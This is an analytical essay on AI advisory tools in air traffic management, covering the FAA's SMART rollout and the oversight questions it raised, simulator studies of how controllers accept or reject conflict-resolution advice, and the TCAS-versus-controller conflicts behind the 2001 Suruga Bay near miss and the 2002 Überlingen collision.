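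The average has no stated baseline. Air traffic managers rerouted flights around storms long before SMART, so some of the 180 flights would probably have got a better route without it. If the FAA compared each flight with the route its airline first filed, it has credited SMART with improvements that managers used to make themselves.

It also matters whether the 10 minutes was measured or forecast by the software. Some forecasts will be too high and others too low. Specialists who relay the recommendations with the largest forecast savings will tend to pick ones whose forecasts are too high, so the flights would save less time than forecast even if the software's forecasts were right on average.

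The figures also don't cover effects on other flights. If an aircraft takes a gap in the traffic that another would have used, it saves ten minutes, but the other may lose five.

The most useful missing figure is the number of recommendations staff rejected. If SMART made 200 recommendations and staff accepted 180, either the advice was very good or staff reviewed it very lightly. If it made 2,000 and staff accepted 180, they rejected more than nine in ten, and the FAA would need to know why before deploying the tool nationwide. DB InfraGO counted both acceptances and rejections of its dispatching assistant's advice, but the FAA has released only the equivalent of the acceptances.

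The FAA could run a fair test of SMART fairly simply. Specialists would record its recommendations every day but pass them on only on randomly chosen days, and the FAA would then compare total delay across the region, including flights that nobody rerouted. However, SMART saved an average of about 36 minutes a day in the Washington trial, and ordinary variation in the weather would hide an effect that small. The FAA would need many more recommendations or a much longer trial. The expansion to 22 centres would have been a good opportunity to start one, with some centres chosen at random to go first.

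### Who can say no, and when

In their letter of 9 October, which also covered statistics, the lawmakers asked whether the FAA had completed a formal safety assessment, whether it had skipped any steps to meet the launch date, and whether the Transportation Department's leadership had chosen that date. They also asked how SMART performs in severe weather, with poor data or during an outage, and whether the government classes it as high-impact AI, a classification that would require testing and training before use.

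Their most precise questions were about overrides, including how much weight controllers and traffic specialists should give a SMART recommendation compared with other factors. Staff who are formally free to decline advice may still feel that they have to accept it, especially if they must justify a refusal but not an acceptance. The FAA could usefully respond by naming the considerations that always come first, such as a sector's traffic limit, and asking for the same paperwork whether the manager accepts or declines the advice.

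They also asked whether staff can override a recommendation after local leadership has accepted it. Public statements differ on who makes the decision. On launch day, the FAA said that local leadership at each facility can accept or decline a suggestion (Belmore, 2026, *Beyer calls on FAA to suspend AI-supported air traffic tool*). Willis (2026), in *Panic as Trump admin rolls out ‘actually insane’ flight tool*, relays a New York Times report in which FAA officials describe recommendations that controllers can "choose to heed or ignore". Phillip Buckendorf, the head of Air Space Intelligence, told NPR that the tool is for the traffic managers who oversee the whole country's airspace: "They make the decision, they are the decider, they are the judge."

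All three could be true of different steps, but none settles what a controller should do when a plan is unwise but not yet unsafe and the controller's own manager has approved it. If two of the twelve flights at 3 p.m. get too close, the controller must turn one, whatever the plan was. The answer is less clear if the flights are still far enough apart and the sector is just busier than the controller would like.

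Letting the controller refuse would make use of newer information than the manager had at noon, but the flights would have to go somewhere, and controllers in the neighbouring sector have planned their afternoon without them. One workable rule would be for controllers to act at once when safety requires it and otherwise to ask a supervisor, who could reopen the decision with the Command Center. The FAA may already have such a rule, but controllers would need to know about it before the storm.

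Finally, the lawmakers asked how the FAA records acceptances and overrides, and whether they go into the National Traffic Management Log or a similar system. Without a record of who rejected a recommendation, when and why, the agency can't tell whether managers accept recommendations because the advice is good or because they rely on it too much, or whether they reject them out of good judgement or too little trust. It also can't find out which factors SMART keeps leaving out. If the record showed that managers at one centre often declined recommendations because their staff were inexperienced, the engineers could add staff experience to the data.

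A log also affects who gets the blame. If it records only that a local manager clicked "accept", an investigator will see one person's decision, even though the software forecast the gap and two national offices passed the plan on. A fair record would include what the manager and each office saw at the time.

### The replies

The FAA says people stay in charge because FAA staff review every recommendation and SMART can't replace controllers or take control of an aircraft. Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy has called it essentially "dumb AI". This defence partly persuaded at least one critic, Representative Don Beyer, whose district includes Reagan National and who had demanded an immediate suspension on launch day. Graham (2026), in *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool*, reported on 2 October that a conversation with the FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, had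 eased some of Beyer's worries. Beyer still joined the others in asking for a pause a week later.

Human review is a weaker safeguard if the reviewers don't know the tool, because a controller who has never seen SMART make a mistake has little basis for guessing when it might be making one. The National Air Traffic Controllers Association, the controllers' union, told Daleo that it "has not been involved in the design, testing, or implementation" of SMART. The lawmakers had heard from several sources that front-line staff learned of the launch only days before, or not at all.

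Airlines were more involved in the work. The heads of United, Delta, American and Southwest praised SMART in the FAA's announcement, though Politico had reported three days earlier that airlines were privately panicking about the speed of the rollout. Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, also sells software to United and Delta. Nothing suggests that SMART favours the company's other customers, but a rival airline could reasonably ask who checks for this. In Germany, the rail regulator does so for DB InfraGO's assistant. The lawmakers asked who would oversee SMART.

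On 13 October House Democrats also asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, to examine the software. They feared, among other things, that it would "hallucinate safety-critical information". Inventing facts is a typical failure of language models, but the FAA has not explained which kinds of AI model SMART uses. Buckendorf's description of software that "does the math" suggests forecasting and optimisation. Such a tool is more likely to fail by predicting with high confidence a gap in a storm that then closes. A manager would find that error harder to spot than an invented airport, because a wrong forecast looks the same as a right one until the weather arrives.

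The lawmakers had asked the FAA to answer their questions about testing and training by 19 October, but its announcement of 10 November didn't address them. On 24 November, 24 House Democrats wrote again. They had still received no substantive evidence that the FAA had properly validated SMART, according to *Lawmakers Question FAA's Nationwide AI Rollout* (Ryan, 2026). They also raised reports that the agency may have retaliated against employees who questioned the pace of the rollout. If those reports are true, they undermine the FAA's main defence, because staff review protects passengers only if staff feel safe saying no.

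The Democrats asked for answers by 30 November. The FAA declined to comment publicly and promised to reply to them directly, according to *US lawmakers raise alarm at national use of FAA AI aviation tool*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. No reply or evaluation appears to have become public by early December.

### The ground stop of 13 November

On 13 November, three days after the expansion, the FAA halted departures across the country from about 3:54 p.m. to 8:15 p.m. Eastern time. More than 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and at least 827 flights had diverted by 7:05 p.m. Airlines cancelled flights for an estimated 1.5 million passengers.

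Officials blamed overloaded switches and routers in the FAA's ageing telecommunications network. Radar data and contact with aircraft had become unreliable, though neither failed completely. *FAA Rules Out SMART AI System as Cause of Nationwide Ground Stop* (Ryan, 2026) quotes Duffy as saying that evening, "There's no possible way SMART would have impacted what happened." He said this was because SMART is not connected to STARS or ERAM, the systems controllers use to track aircraft.

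That was a strong claim to make while the investigation was still open, and the reason given doesn't fully support it. Without that connection, SMART could not have put false data on controllers' screens. But the network was what failed, and software can overload a network without sending anything to a screen. Air Space Intelligence, which makes SMART, went further and ruled out SMART, all its other products and its "integration with FAA and ATC" as causes. The FAA has since ruled out SMART too. The only evidence for a link is the timing, so SMART very probably played no part in the failure.

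The ground stop is more relevant to a failure of SMART itself, and the lawmakers asked on 24 November what backup the FAA has for one. Closing a large rectangle around a storm wastes airspace, but it leaves room for error, and a planner can do it without much computing. If the FAA gets used to routing flights through narrow gaps and the forecasts stop on a stormy afternoon, planners will have more aircraft to move, less room to move them and less recent practice at closing large areas.

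### Alaska Airlines' dispatchers

Air Space Intelligence's software has a longer record at Alaska Airlines, which in 2021 became the first airline to use the company's Flyways. Airline dispatchers plan and follow their own company's flights but do not control traffic. *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (Rose, 2026), an NPR report, describes Alaska's dispatchers at work in a room near Seattle, where they guide most of the airline's roughly 1,500 daily flights using as many as five screens each. Flyways combines traffic, wind and weather into a forecast and suggests routes, and the dispatcher chooses one.

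Bret Peyton, who manages the operation, recalled that it took a while to convince the dispatchers that Flyways was an aid and would not "run rogue and make weird decisions". He thinks they accepted it fairly quickly once they saw results, which were almost immediate. Buckendorf says the change was hard for people who had spent 10 or 20 years making decisions from static displays and now had to work from a prediction.

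The airline puts the savings at tens of thousands of flying hours and roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. At the FAA's ratio for SMART, 80 gallons for every 10 minutes, a million gallons corresponds to about 2,100 hours, far fewer than the airline reports. Perhaps the airline counted the hours over several years or in some other way, but the figures are too rough to use for predicting what SMART will save.

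Peyton gives a manager's account, and the growing trust it describes isn't necessarily well placed. When dispatchers see suggested routes save fuel, they learn little about the rare cases in which the software is wrong.

The conditions for trust were also better at Alaska. Air Space Intelligence worked closely with the airline from the start to build Flyways, while the controllers' union had no part in SMART. An Alaska dispatcher who accepts a good suggestion works for the company that saves the fuel, and can see the result the same day. A manager at an en route centre who accepts a reroute may get a busier sector, while the benefit goes to an airline and its passengers. That manager has good reason to be harder to convince, so a high rejection rate at the centres would not necessarily mean that the staff were stubborn.

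## Conflict-resolution advice in controller simulators

SMART plans the flow of traffic and leaves controllers to keep individual aircraft apart. Other software advises them on that task, and European researchers have tested several such tools with controllers in simulators. The advice was usually sound, so these tests mostly show why controllers reject advice that would have worked. In experiments on route planning, some of the computer's advice was poor, so those experiments show how people come to accept advice they should have rejected.

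### Two aircraft on crossing paths

Suppose two aircraft at the same altitude are approaching the same point at right angles. The controller usually has to keep them at least five nautical miles apart horizontally or 1,000 feet vertically. Either aircraft can climb, descend, change speed or turn to pass behind the other. A conflict-resolution advisory is a ground tool's suggestion to the controller of which aircraft should do what, such as a 15-degree right turn for the northbound one. A TCAS resolution advisory, by contrast, goes straight to the pilots from a system on board.

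If one aircraft crosses the point when the other still has $d$ miles to go, the smallest distance between them will be

$$\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}$$

The two aircraft need a gap of about seven miles at the crossing, or just under a minute of flying time, to pass five miles apart. A cautious controller who wants them ten miles apart needs a gap of 14 miles, or nearly two minutes. Both plans are safe, but the wider gap takes the turning aircraft further out of its way. Controllers also differ over which aircraft to turn and whether to turn one a lot or both a little.

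This makes overrides hard to judge. When several solutions are safe, choosing a different one from the one advised may add only a mile or two of flying by the model's estimate, so a small factor the model omits can justify rejecting the advice. For example, the controller may find another solution easier to monitor.

### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

The European project MUFASA tested whether controllers would accept advice more readily if it matched their own way of working, which the researchers called strategic conformance. Sixteen controllers first resolved conflicts by hand. Later they saw disguised versions of the same traffic, with advice they thought came from a machine. Some of the advice was their own earlier solution.

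Controllers accepted advice more often, agreed with it more and responded to it faster when it matched their own solutions. But they still rejected their own solutions in about 25% of cases, according to Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2015) in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*.

Those rejections were not necessarily mistakes, because the controller may have replaced one safe solution with another. But they make rejection rates harder to interpret. If controllers reject a quarter of their own solutions, a manager whose staff reject a quarter of a new tool's advice has little reason to think the advice is bad.

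### Inconsistency, bias or a poor display

Westin and colleagues tested three possible explanations on 14 Swedish controllers. Nine were trainees just starting on-the-job training, and five had between 15 months and 24 years of experience. In the first week, each controller resolved the same right-angle conflict four times without help, with other traffic situations in between to keep them from recognising it. Two weeks later, they faced it again with advice that followed either their own solutions or a colleague's different but acceptable one. The researchers told them the advice would always solve the conflict, though not always in the best way.

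Whether these controllers were consistent depended on what counted as the same solution. Seven always turned their chosen aircraft behind the other, four always turned it in front, and three did each twice. Only six always chose the same aircraft to turn. Seven consistently had aircraft A pass behind aircraft B, yet when the researchers asked participants for their preferred solution, none chose that arrangement and four chose the reverse.

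It would not take much inconsistency to produce MUFASA's result. Suppose that a controller chooses between two solutions, makes the usual choice with probability $p$, and rejects any advice that differs from today's choice. If the advice is one of the controller's past solutions picked at random, the two differ with probability

$$2p(1-p)$$

This is about 25% when $p$ is 0.85, so a controller who solves a conflict the usual way 17 times out of 20 could reject a quarter of their own solutions without distrusting the machine.

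To test for bias against machines, the researchers told the five experienced controllers in one session that the advice came from another controller, and in the other that it came from automation. The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 advisories, which left almost no room for a difference between the sessions. Two admitted accepting advice they disagreed with. In a questionnaire, the group rated the "human" solutions as slightly safer and more like their own, although the solutions were the same. They may have had some prejudice against automation, but it didn't affect what they did in the simulator.

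The nine trainees tested two versions of the display. One showed which headings were safe at the aircraft's current speed, and the other showed this for all its possible speeds. The trainees found the fuller version more cluttered but thought it made the reasons for the advice easier to understand. Which version they used made no difference to how often they accepted the advice. They accepted 14 of the 18 advisories that matched their own style and 12 of the 18 that didn't, a difference small enough to be chance.

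Westin and colleagues think inconsistency could account for the 25%, but they also suggest that MUFASA may have defined controllers' styles wrongly. Inconsistency seems the best of the three explanations, though 14 people are too few to settle it.

One proposal is that a new tool should at first match each controller's style, then move gradually towards better solutions as trust grows. This might help a good tool gain acceptance in its first months, but the trust would rest on weak evidence. A controller who has watched a tool repeat their own choices for six months has learned very little about how good its advice is when it differs from theirs. Advice tailored to each controller could also make handovers harder, because the next controller has to understand what the last one was doing and why.

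### Personal advice against optimised advice

A later project, MAHALO, tested personalized advice on more controllers and varied how much the tool explained. Published counts of the participants differ. Westin, Borst and colleagues report in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution* that 34 took part and that they dropped two because of faulty data, leaving 18 in Italy and 14 in Sweden. The project's design guidelines, *Learning for Air Traffic Management* (Cocchioni, Bonelli and colleagues, 2023), give 35 in one place and 36 in another. The figure should be 34, because the paper by Westin and colleagues is more detailed and so the better source. The 36 may include two people who did only the preliminary session, since the software's training data contained 1,296 solutions, which equals 36 from each of 36 people.

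In the preliminary session, controllers resolved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, they supervised a software agent that handled routine traffic and suggested a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. Each controller dealt with 18 conflicts, one for every combination of two traffic situations, three kinds of advice and three levels of explanation.

Personal advice followed the controller's own habits, and group advice followed those of the participants as a whole. Optimised advice was designed to keep the aircraft apart with the smallest detour, regardless of habits. At the lowest level of explanation, the screen showed only a line for the new heading. The middle level added a diagram of safe and unsafe headings and speeds, and the highest also gave a written explanation that included how far apart the aircraft would pass.

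The researchers had too little data on each controller for machine learning to work well, so they built the models behind the personal advice by hand from patterns in each controller's solutions. Most controllers varied in which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much.

Agreement with the three kinds of advice differed from one situation to the next:

| Country and situation | Passing distance in the optimised advice (nautical miles) | Advice with the highest agreement |
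|---|---|---|
| Italy, A | 6.6 | Optimised |
| Italy, B | 7.7 | Depended on the level of explanation |
| Sweden, A | 10.7 | Personal and optimised |
| Sweden, B | 10.5 | Personal and group |

In Italy's situation A, controllers changed the passing distance by about 0.5 miles on average when the advice was optimised and 1.6 miles when it was personal. When they saw only the line, they rated the optimised advice as more like their own solution than the personal advice was.

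Passing distance helps to explain these mixed results. In Italy, the optimised advice came early and kept the aircraft 6.6 to 7.7 miles apart. In Sweden, where the researchers had set up the optimiser differently, the advice came later and kept the aircraft more than ten miles apart, and many controllers reduced that distance. Westin and colleagues split each country's controllers by how close their usual passing distance was to the optimiser's, and the closer half generally responded better to its advice. In Italy's situation B, with the fullest explanation, the typical controller in the closer half did not change the distance, while the typical controller in the other half changed it by 2.6 miles. This finding is promising but not firm, because the groups had only seven or nine people each and most of the comparisons showed no significant difference. It suggests letting controllers set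 a preferred passing distance, which would be much simpler than modelling each person's whole style.

More explanation had no significant overall effect, and it tended to make controllers respond less favourably. Westin and colleagues suggest that the diagram and text let controllers see the tool's target distance and notice when it differed from the one they wanted. If so, the explanations worked, even though controllers didn't respond more favourably. A good explanation should lead people to reject bad advice as well as accept good advice, but MAHALO didn't deliberately include unsafe advice, so it couldn't test whether explanations helped controllers reject it.

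Cocchioni and colleagues conclude that controllers don't need explanations from a system that gives the right advice. That is true but doesn't help a controller much, because the controller needs a way to tell whether the advice is right. Advice that matches the controller's own plan seems to need no checking, but a tool that imitates the controller may repeat the controller's mistakes, such as overlooking a third aircraft.

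### Why experts preferred no explanation

The ARTIMATION project tested explanations on 21 people in France. *Examining Decision-Making in Air Traffic Control* (Hurter, Degas and colleagues, 2024) describes 11 experts, mostly instructors, and 10 students about to leave for their first control centres. The abstract reverses the two numbers, but the paper's account of the recruitment and interviews supports 11 experts and 10 students.

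The advice came from a genetic algorithm, which improves solutions by a process loosely like evolution. It starts with many possible sets of flight paths and scores each set on how long any conflicts last, how far the aircraft fly and how many instructions the controller must give. It then keeps mostly the best sets, changes and combines them, and repeats.

Participants watched 45 seconds of traffic, studied the advice for up to a minute and drew the solution they would use. They saw the advice in three forms. The "black box" showed only the new paths and the instructions for flying them. A heat map added green areas where the aircraft could safely go and red areas where they would conflict. A storyboard showed the solution step by step, with a less efficient alternative and the last safe moment to act.

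Participants found the black box easier to understand than the storyboard and more acceptable than either the storyboard or the heat map. In interviews, all 11 experts and six of the ten students preferred it. The experts said it was straightforward and let them decide faster. Brain recordings gave better results for the storyboard among experts and the heat map among students, but those differences were not statistically significant.

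The black box was also the most familiar of the three, and participants had little training on the other two. They rated their own understanding, which isn't the same as being able to spot an error. Still, a controller who spends a minute studying an explanation isn't watching the rest of the sector, which worried several participants.

Experts gave two other reasons for rejecting advice, both of which designers should take seriously. The algorithm tended to move as few aircraft as possible and did not account for fairness between flights, while experienced controllers sometimes moved several aircraft so that no single flight bore the whole delay. One controller also worried about being unable to recover quickly if someone else's solution went wrong. A solution with a slightly longer detour may be safer if the controller understands it well enough to fix it.

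Students trusted the advice more than experts did. They gave it the same weight as their own plan, and when the two differed they were more likely to doubt themselves. Experts treated their own plan as the default, which the advice had to improve on. A control centre that tested a tool only on recent graduates could therefore overestimate how readily its other staff would accept it, and miss objections that take years of experience to form.

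### Explanations for the record

Most of these projects started with a type of explanation and asked whether controllers liked it. Researchers in Singapore instead asked for what purposes controllers would want an explanation. For *Do ATCOs Need Explanations, and Why?* (ATCO is short for air traffic control officer), Fennedy, Hilburn and colleagues (2025) interviewed eight licensed controllers from four countries by video for two to three and a half hours each. The researchers described an imaginary conflict in a busy sector, where an AI system suggests turning one aircraft and changing the altitude of the other. They then asked whether each of 11 goals a controller might have would call for an explanation.

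All eight participants wanted an explanation when writing a report on their actions, and seven wanted one when justifying a decision to a supervisor. Six wanted one to learn from the AI, or to find out why it had treated two similar conflicts differently. Seven didn't need one when the advice matched their own view. They were divided over whether an explanation would help when they disagreed with the advice, which is when they would have to decide whether to override it.

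The controllers mostly wanted explanations for accountability, but when they ranked the 11 goals, they put safety at the top and reports and talking to supervisors at the bottom. With eight participants, the differences in ranking were not statistically significant. The controllers also didn't have to act on any advice, so their answers show what they expect to want, which may change when they are handling live traffic.

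Some participants hoped AI could help write the report, and two thought it could do so in a way that protected them. Employers should be wary of that, because if the software writes a persuasive reason the next day, an investigator learns nothing about why the controller accepted the advice. As with SMART, the record should show what the controller saw at the time. The controller's own reasons should be recorded separately, even if the software helps type them up.

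### A route between two thunderstorms

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) asked 30 airline pilots to replan flights around bad weather, a task that pilots share with airline dispatchers and controllers. Ten pilots sketched their own routes while the computer calculated fuel and arrival times. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within them. The last ten had all these tools, and the computer also proposed a route at the start.

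The researchers chose one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, because the computer's automatic proposal was poor. It suggested passing between two severe thunderstorms because it treated the weather forecast as certain. A route further west was better. Four of the ten pilots who received the automatic proposal chose the route between the storms, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who had to sketch their own. The groups were small, and a gap as large as the one between four and one would appear about 30% of the time even if the tools made no difference.

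Another case gives stronger evidence that the computer changed how pilots thought, although none of the routes they chose was bad. Nine of the ten pilots in each group with computer-generated routes took the computer's path, which passed fairly close to a storm. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six stayed further away. To sketch a route, pilots had to choose each leg in turn, so they zoomed in near the storm and saw what would happen if the forecast was slightly wrong. Most of the others looked at the route on a map of the whole country and decided it was fine.

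The pilots who flew between the thunderstorms had considered alternatives to the computer's proposal. Nine of the ten who received the automatic proposal worked out routes in more than one direction, more than in either of the other groups. Several considered going west but ruled it out because they saw moderate turbulence near the end of that route. They then went back to the computer's proposal without considering how uncertain the weather around it was. One of them later admitted that he preferred the western route.

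The override rule requires controllers to compare the recommendation with the alternative. The controllers did this poorly, rejecting the alternative for one fault while hardly examining the recommendation. Telling them to consider other options would not have helped, because they had already done so.

Removing the computer's suggestions would not have been enough either. In another case, four of the ten pilots who sketched their own routes flew south into headwinds, which used about 3% more fuel and took eight minutes longer. None of the pilots who received an automatic proposal did this. Layton and colleagues suggest that the computer should offer the best route on each side of a storm, so that the pilot has to compare them and choose. They warn, though, that pilots might overlook a better route that the computer had missed.

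The experiment also complicates MAHALO's guideline that advice should come before the controller has decided what to do. Good advice saves time when it comes early, but a controller who already has a rough plan can compare the advice with it and is less likely to adopt a bad suggestion by default. The tool could wait until the controller has had a chance to look at a conflict that is ten minutes away, but it should show its solution immediately when only one minute is left.

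Smith has since led work on *Human Factors Guidance for the Integration of Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (Smith, Roth and colleagues, 2025), which was written for the FAA and covers tools that raise alerts, help to diagnose faults or recommend plans. It is for the engineers and managers who build and buy such tools, and for human factors specialists.

### Poor advice under pressure

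An earlier FAA experiment tested what happens when advice on traffic flow is unreliable. Woroch, Zingale and Masalonis (2017), in *Traffic Flow Management Tools*, gave 16 volunteers with no experience of the work four minutes to reroute five flights around a storm. For each flight, they had to choose from six routes, which the researchers scored as

$$8.1(70-W) + 14(20-C_1) + 9(20-C_2) + 7.4(20-D)$$

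$W$ is the severity of the weather, $C_1$ and $C_2$ are the numbers of aircraft on the route in the volunteer's own airspace and the neighbouring airspace, and $D$ is the delay in minutes. One more aircraft in the volunteer's own airspace counted as much as nearly two minutes of delay. Because the researchers chose this objective function, they always knew the best answer, which is unusual in research on how controllers resolve conflicts.

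In most rounds, a tool recommended either one route or three. A single recommendation was the best route for four of the five flights when the tool was reliable, and always the second or third best when it was unreliable. Volunteers could check other routes, but each check took three seconds. Meanwhile, they had to answer messages and watch for crowded sectors, and the researchers varied how often these came up.

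Scores were lowest when the volunteers were busy and the tool was unreliable. Poor advice did less harm when the volunteers had time to check other routes. Good advice worked better as a single recommendation than as a list of three, which is evidence against always offering several options.

Half of the volunteers saw three extra training slides, which explained that one of the tool's two versions was better at eastbound flights and the other at westbound flights. Those who saw the slides scored higher than the others when they were busy, but not when they had time to spare.

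Controllers could learn in training where a tool tends to go wrong, and then need to see only its recommendation on the screen, without an explanation. This might suit ARTIMATION's experts, who had no time for explanations during a conflict. However, real tools rarely fail in a tidy pattern, and someone has to find the pattern before anyone can teach it.

### Outside the simulator

Nobody in these experiments was responsible for real aircraft, which may be why the experienced Swedish controllers accepted 19 of 20 advisories, including some they disagreed with. Accepting was easy, and they would never have to explain the result to anyone. With passengers on board, they might be much more cautious. They might also accept more advisories if they were tired or had 15 other aircraft to watch.

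Staff have accepted a smaller share of algorithmic advice in real work than in simulators. During a six-month trial that began in mid-2020, Alaska Airlines' dispatchers accepted 32% of the suggestions from Flyways, according to Aerospace America. The airline still bought the tool, which shows that a tool can be worth paying for even when staff reject about two thirds of its advice. A suggestion that would save a few minutes of flying is easier to ignore than one that prevents a conflict, but the low figure is still a reason not to use acceptance in a simulator to predict acceptance at work.

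Rare failures are harder still to study. The 32 controllers in MAHALO's final sample handled 576 conflicts in total. If a tool gave dangerous advice once in 10,000 conflicts, a trial of that size would have about a 94% chance of showing none. Researchers can add failures on purpose, but participants then meet them far more often than they would at work and may learn to expect them. Parasuraman's experiments suggest that people notice fewer failures when automation has been consistently reliable, so controllers could look more vigilant in a simulator with many planted errors than they would be after a year without any.

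Participants also had no colleagues to ask about the tool, and trust seems to depend on colleagues. Ethnographies of British controllers published in 2025 and 2026 describe trust as built through colleagues, institutions and experience of tools. On this view, a controller's response to an advisory depends partly on what happened the last time a colleague followed one, and on whether management listened to complaints about it. A display experiment leaves out these influences. One controller whom Fennedy and colleagues interviewed said there is "no room for creativity" in live traffic because it makes a controller unpredictable to the rest of the team. That controller preferred solutions that colleagues would readily accept, which is a reason to match advice to the team's habits and not just one person's.

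None of the simulator studies followed controllers for more than a few weeks. Controllers in ARTIMATION expected to check the advice less and lose some of their skill after long use, as Bainbridge predicted. Two warned that trainees who started using AI too early might copy its strategy before developing their own. To test this, a training centre would have to teach some students with the tool and others without it, then compare how well both groups handled traffic without it several years later.

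## Two orders at once: the Japan near miss of 2001 and the Überlingen collision of 2002

The tools in these simulators advise controllers, who often have a minute or more to decide. If a controller misses a conflict, the last defence is a system on board the aircraft, which gives the pilots about half a minute. In Japan in 2001 and over southern Germany in 2002, this system instructed pilots to climb just after a controller had told them to descend, and in both cases the pilots kept descending. About 100 people were hurt in the Japan near miss, and 71 died in the collision over Germany.

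### How TCAS works

The system is called TCAS, short for Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System. International rules use the broader name ACAS. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, explains how it works. TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, which reply with their altitude. The delay before the reply gives the distance, and a directional antenna gives the bearing. Every second, TCAS recalculates the time to the closest approach, which for two aircraft on a collision course is roughly

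$$t = \frac{r}{v_c}$$

where $r$ is the distance between them and $v_c$ is the speed at which they are closing. Over Überlingen, the aircraft were 7.11 nautical miles apart and closing at about 710 knots, which gives 36 seconds.

Above 20,000 feet, TCAS alerts the pilots to traffic about 48 seconds before the closest approach. They should look for the other aircraft but not manoeuvre yet. When about 35 seconds remain, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, an order to climb or descend. If both aircraft have TCAS, the two units coordinate by radio so that one crew gets "climb" and the other "descend".

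A standard order requires 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and TCAS assumes that the pilots start to respond within five seconds. A level aircraft then needs about three more seconds to reach that rate. The height it gains or loses is

$$h = v\left(t - d - \frac{s}{2}\right)$$

where $v$ is the required rate, $t$ the time available, $d$ the delay and $s$ the time spent reaching the rate. With 35 seconds available, $h$ is about 700 feet. Two aircraft that start at the same height therefore end up about 1,400 feet apart if both crews obey. If one obeys and the other stays level, they pass about 700 feet apart. If both descend at the same rate, they may collide.

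TCAS doesn't depend on equipment on the ground, so it still works when air traffic control has failed. But in 2002 this also meant that controllers didn't know what TCAS had ordered unless a pilot told them by radio.

### Suruga Bay, 31 January 2001

At 15:46, a trainee controller cleared Japan Airlines Flight 907 to climb to 39,000 feet, according to the Aviation Safety Network. The flight was a Boeing 747 from Tokyo to Okinawa with 427 people on board. Two minutes later Flight 958, a DC-10 from South Korea to Tokyo's Narita airport, reported at 37,000 feet. Their paths crossed near the city of Yaizu. The trainee noticed the conflict at 15:54 but mixed up the two flights and told the 747 to descend instead of the DC-10.

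The 747's crew stopped climbing and started down. TCAS then ordered them to climb and the DC-10 to descend. The DC-10's crew obeyed but the 747's crew kept descending, so both aircraft were going down towards the same point. The two crews could see each other (FlightGlobal, 2001), but neither could tell from that what the other would do next.

Investigators estimated that the aircraft passed 105 to 165 metres apart horizontally and 20 to 60 metres vertically. Accounts differ on whose last-second manoeuvre prevented a collision. Fullbrook (2002), writing for FlightGlobal, credits the DC-10's pilot, whereas *B747/DC10, Japan Airlines, Suruga Bay Japan, 2001*, an article on the aviation safety site SKYbrary, credits the 747's crew. The 747's manoeuvre injured 88 passengers and 12 crew members.

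In June, The Japan Times' *JAL near collision report released* (2001) described the sequence of orders, so it was public knowledge a year before Überlingen that a crew had descended against a TCAS order because a controller had told them to.

### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The second pair of aircraft were a Tupolev 154 flying from Moscow to Barcelona with 69 people on board and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels with a crew of two. Both were level at 36,000 feet, approaching each other at right angles on a dark, clear night. They were over Germany, but Skyguide, the Swiss air navigation company, controlled that airspace from Zurich. The BFU reconstructed the last 50 seconds from the flight recorders, the TCAS memory and the radio recordings.

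| Seconds before collision | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 43 | Starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly to 35,000 feet | Instructor tells the pilot flying to descend | Stays level |
| 36 | Finishes the instruction | Starts down just as TCAS orders "climb" | TCAS orders "descend", and the captain soon does |
| 33 | | Copilot points out the climb order; instructor replies that the controller is guiding them down | |
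| 29 | Repeats the instruction | Instructor acknowledges it | |
| 22 | | | TCAS orders a faster descent |
| 13 | Misses the Boeing's call | | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 8 | | TCAS orders a faster climb; copilot points this out | |
| 0 | | Collides at 34,890 feet | Collides at 34,890 feet |

The copilot who twice drew attention to the climb order had no official role on this flight and was sitting behind the other pilots. The instructor was the airline's chief pilot. The crew had studied TCAS in class and on the ground but had never practised with it in a simulator, and as far as the airline knew, none of them had received a TCAS order before. The controller's second call ended their discussion of which order to follow. He also told them the other aircraft was to their right when it was to their left, and the instructor searched for it on the wrong side.

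The controller was alone because his colleague was resting, as night staff in Zurich had done for years with their managers' knowledge. He was covering two workstations with different radio frequencies. Technicians working on the system had disconnected the main telephone lines and the visual conflict warning. A delayed Airbus needed guidance into Friedrichshafen, and he tried seven times to call the airport on a faulty backup telephone. German controllers in Karlsruhe got a conflict warning more than two minutes before the collision and tried 11 times to phone him. An audible alarm went off in Zurich 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody heard it.

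The controller told the Tupolev to descend a minute too late to keep the two aircraft the required 1,000 feet apart. When he saw it start to descend, he thought he had solved the problem and went back to the Airbus. His radar picture refreshed every 12 seconds, and it first clearly showed the Boeing's descent eight seconds before the collision.

Even so, his late instruction would probably have prevented the collision if TCAS had not existed. Both aircraft had lost about 1,100 feet by the time they met, so the Boeing would have passed about that far above the Tupolev if it had stayed level. Simulations by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, showed that the aircraft would also have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS accurately. Instead, the Tupolev crew followed the controller and the Boeing crew followed TCAS, so both aircraft descended.

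### What the rules required in 2002

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency that sets global aviation standards, had published several texts on TCAS that were hard to reconcile. One technical annex warned that pilots must avoid manoeuvring against a resolution advisory. But ICAO's flight procedures said TCAS was meant to "assist pilots", and left captains free to use "their best judgement and full authority" to resolve a conflict. A captain could reasonably read this as permission to follow the controller.

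The Tupolev's manual had the same problem. It prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS order, but it also described visual lookout and obeying air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions. Its table of responses to TCAS was headed "recommendation to the crew". The TCAS manufacturer told pilots not to delay a response because of a controller's instruction, yet called the system a backup to air traffic control. European training guidance said pilots should follow TCAS if it conflicted with a controller's instruction, but this was only guidance.

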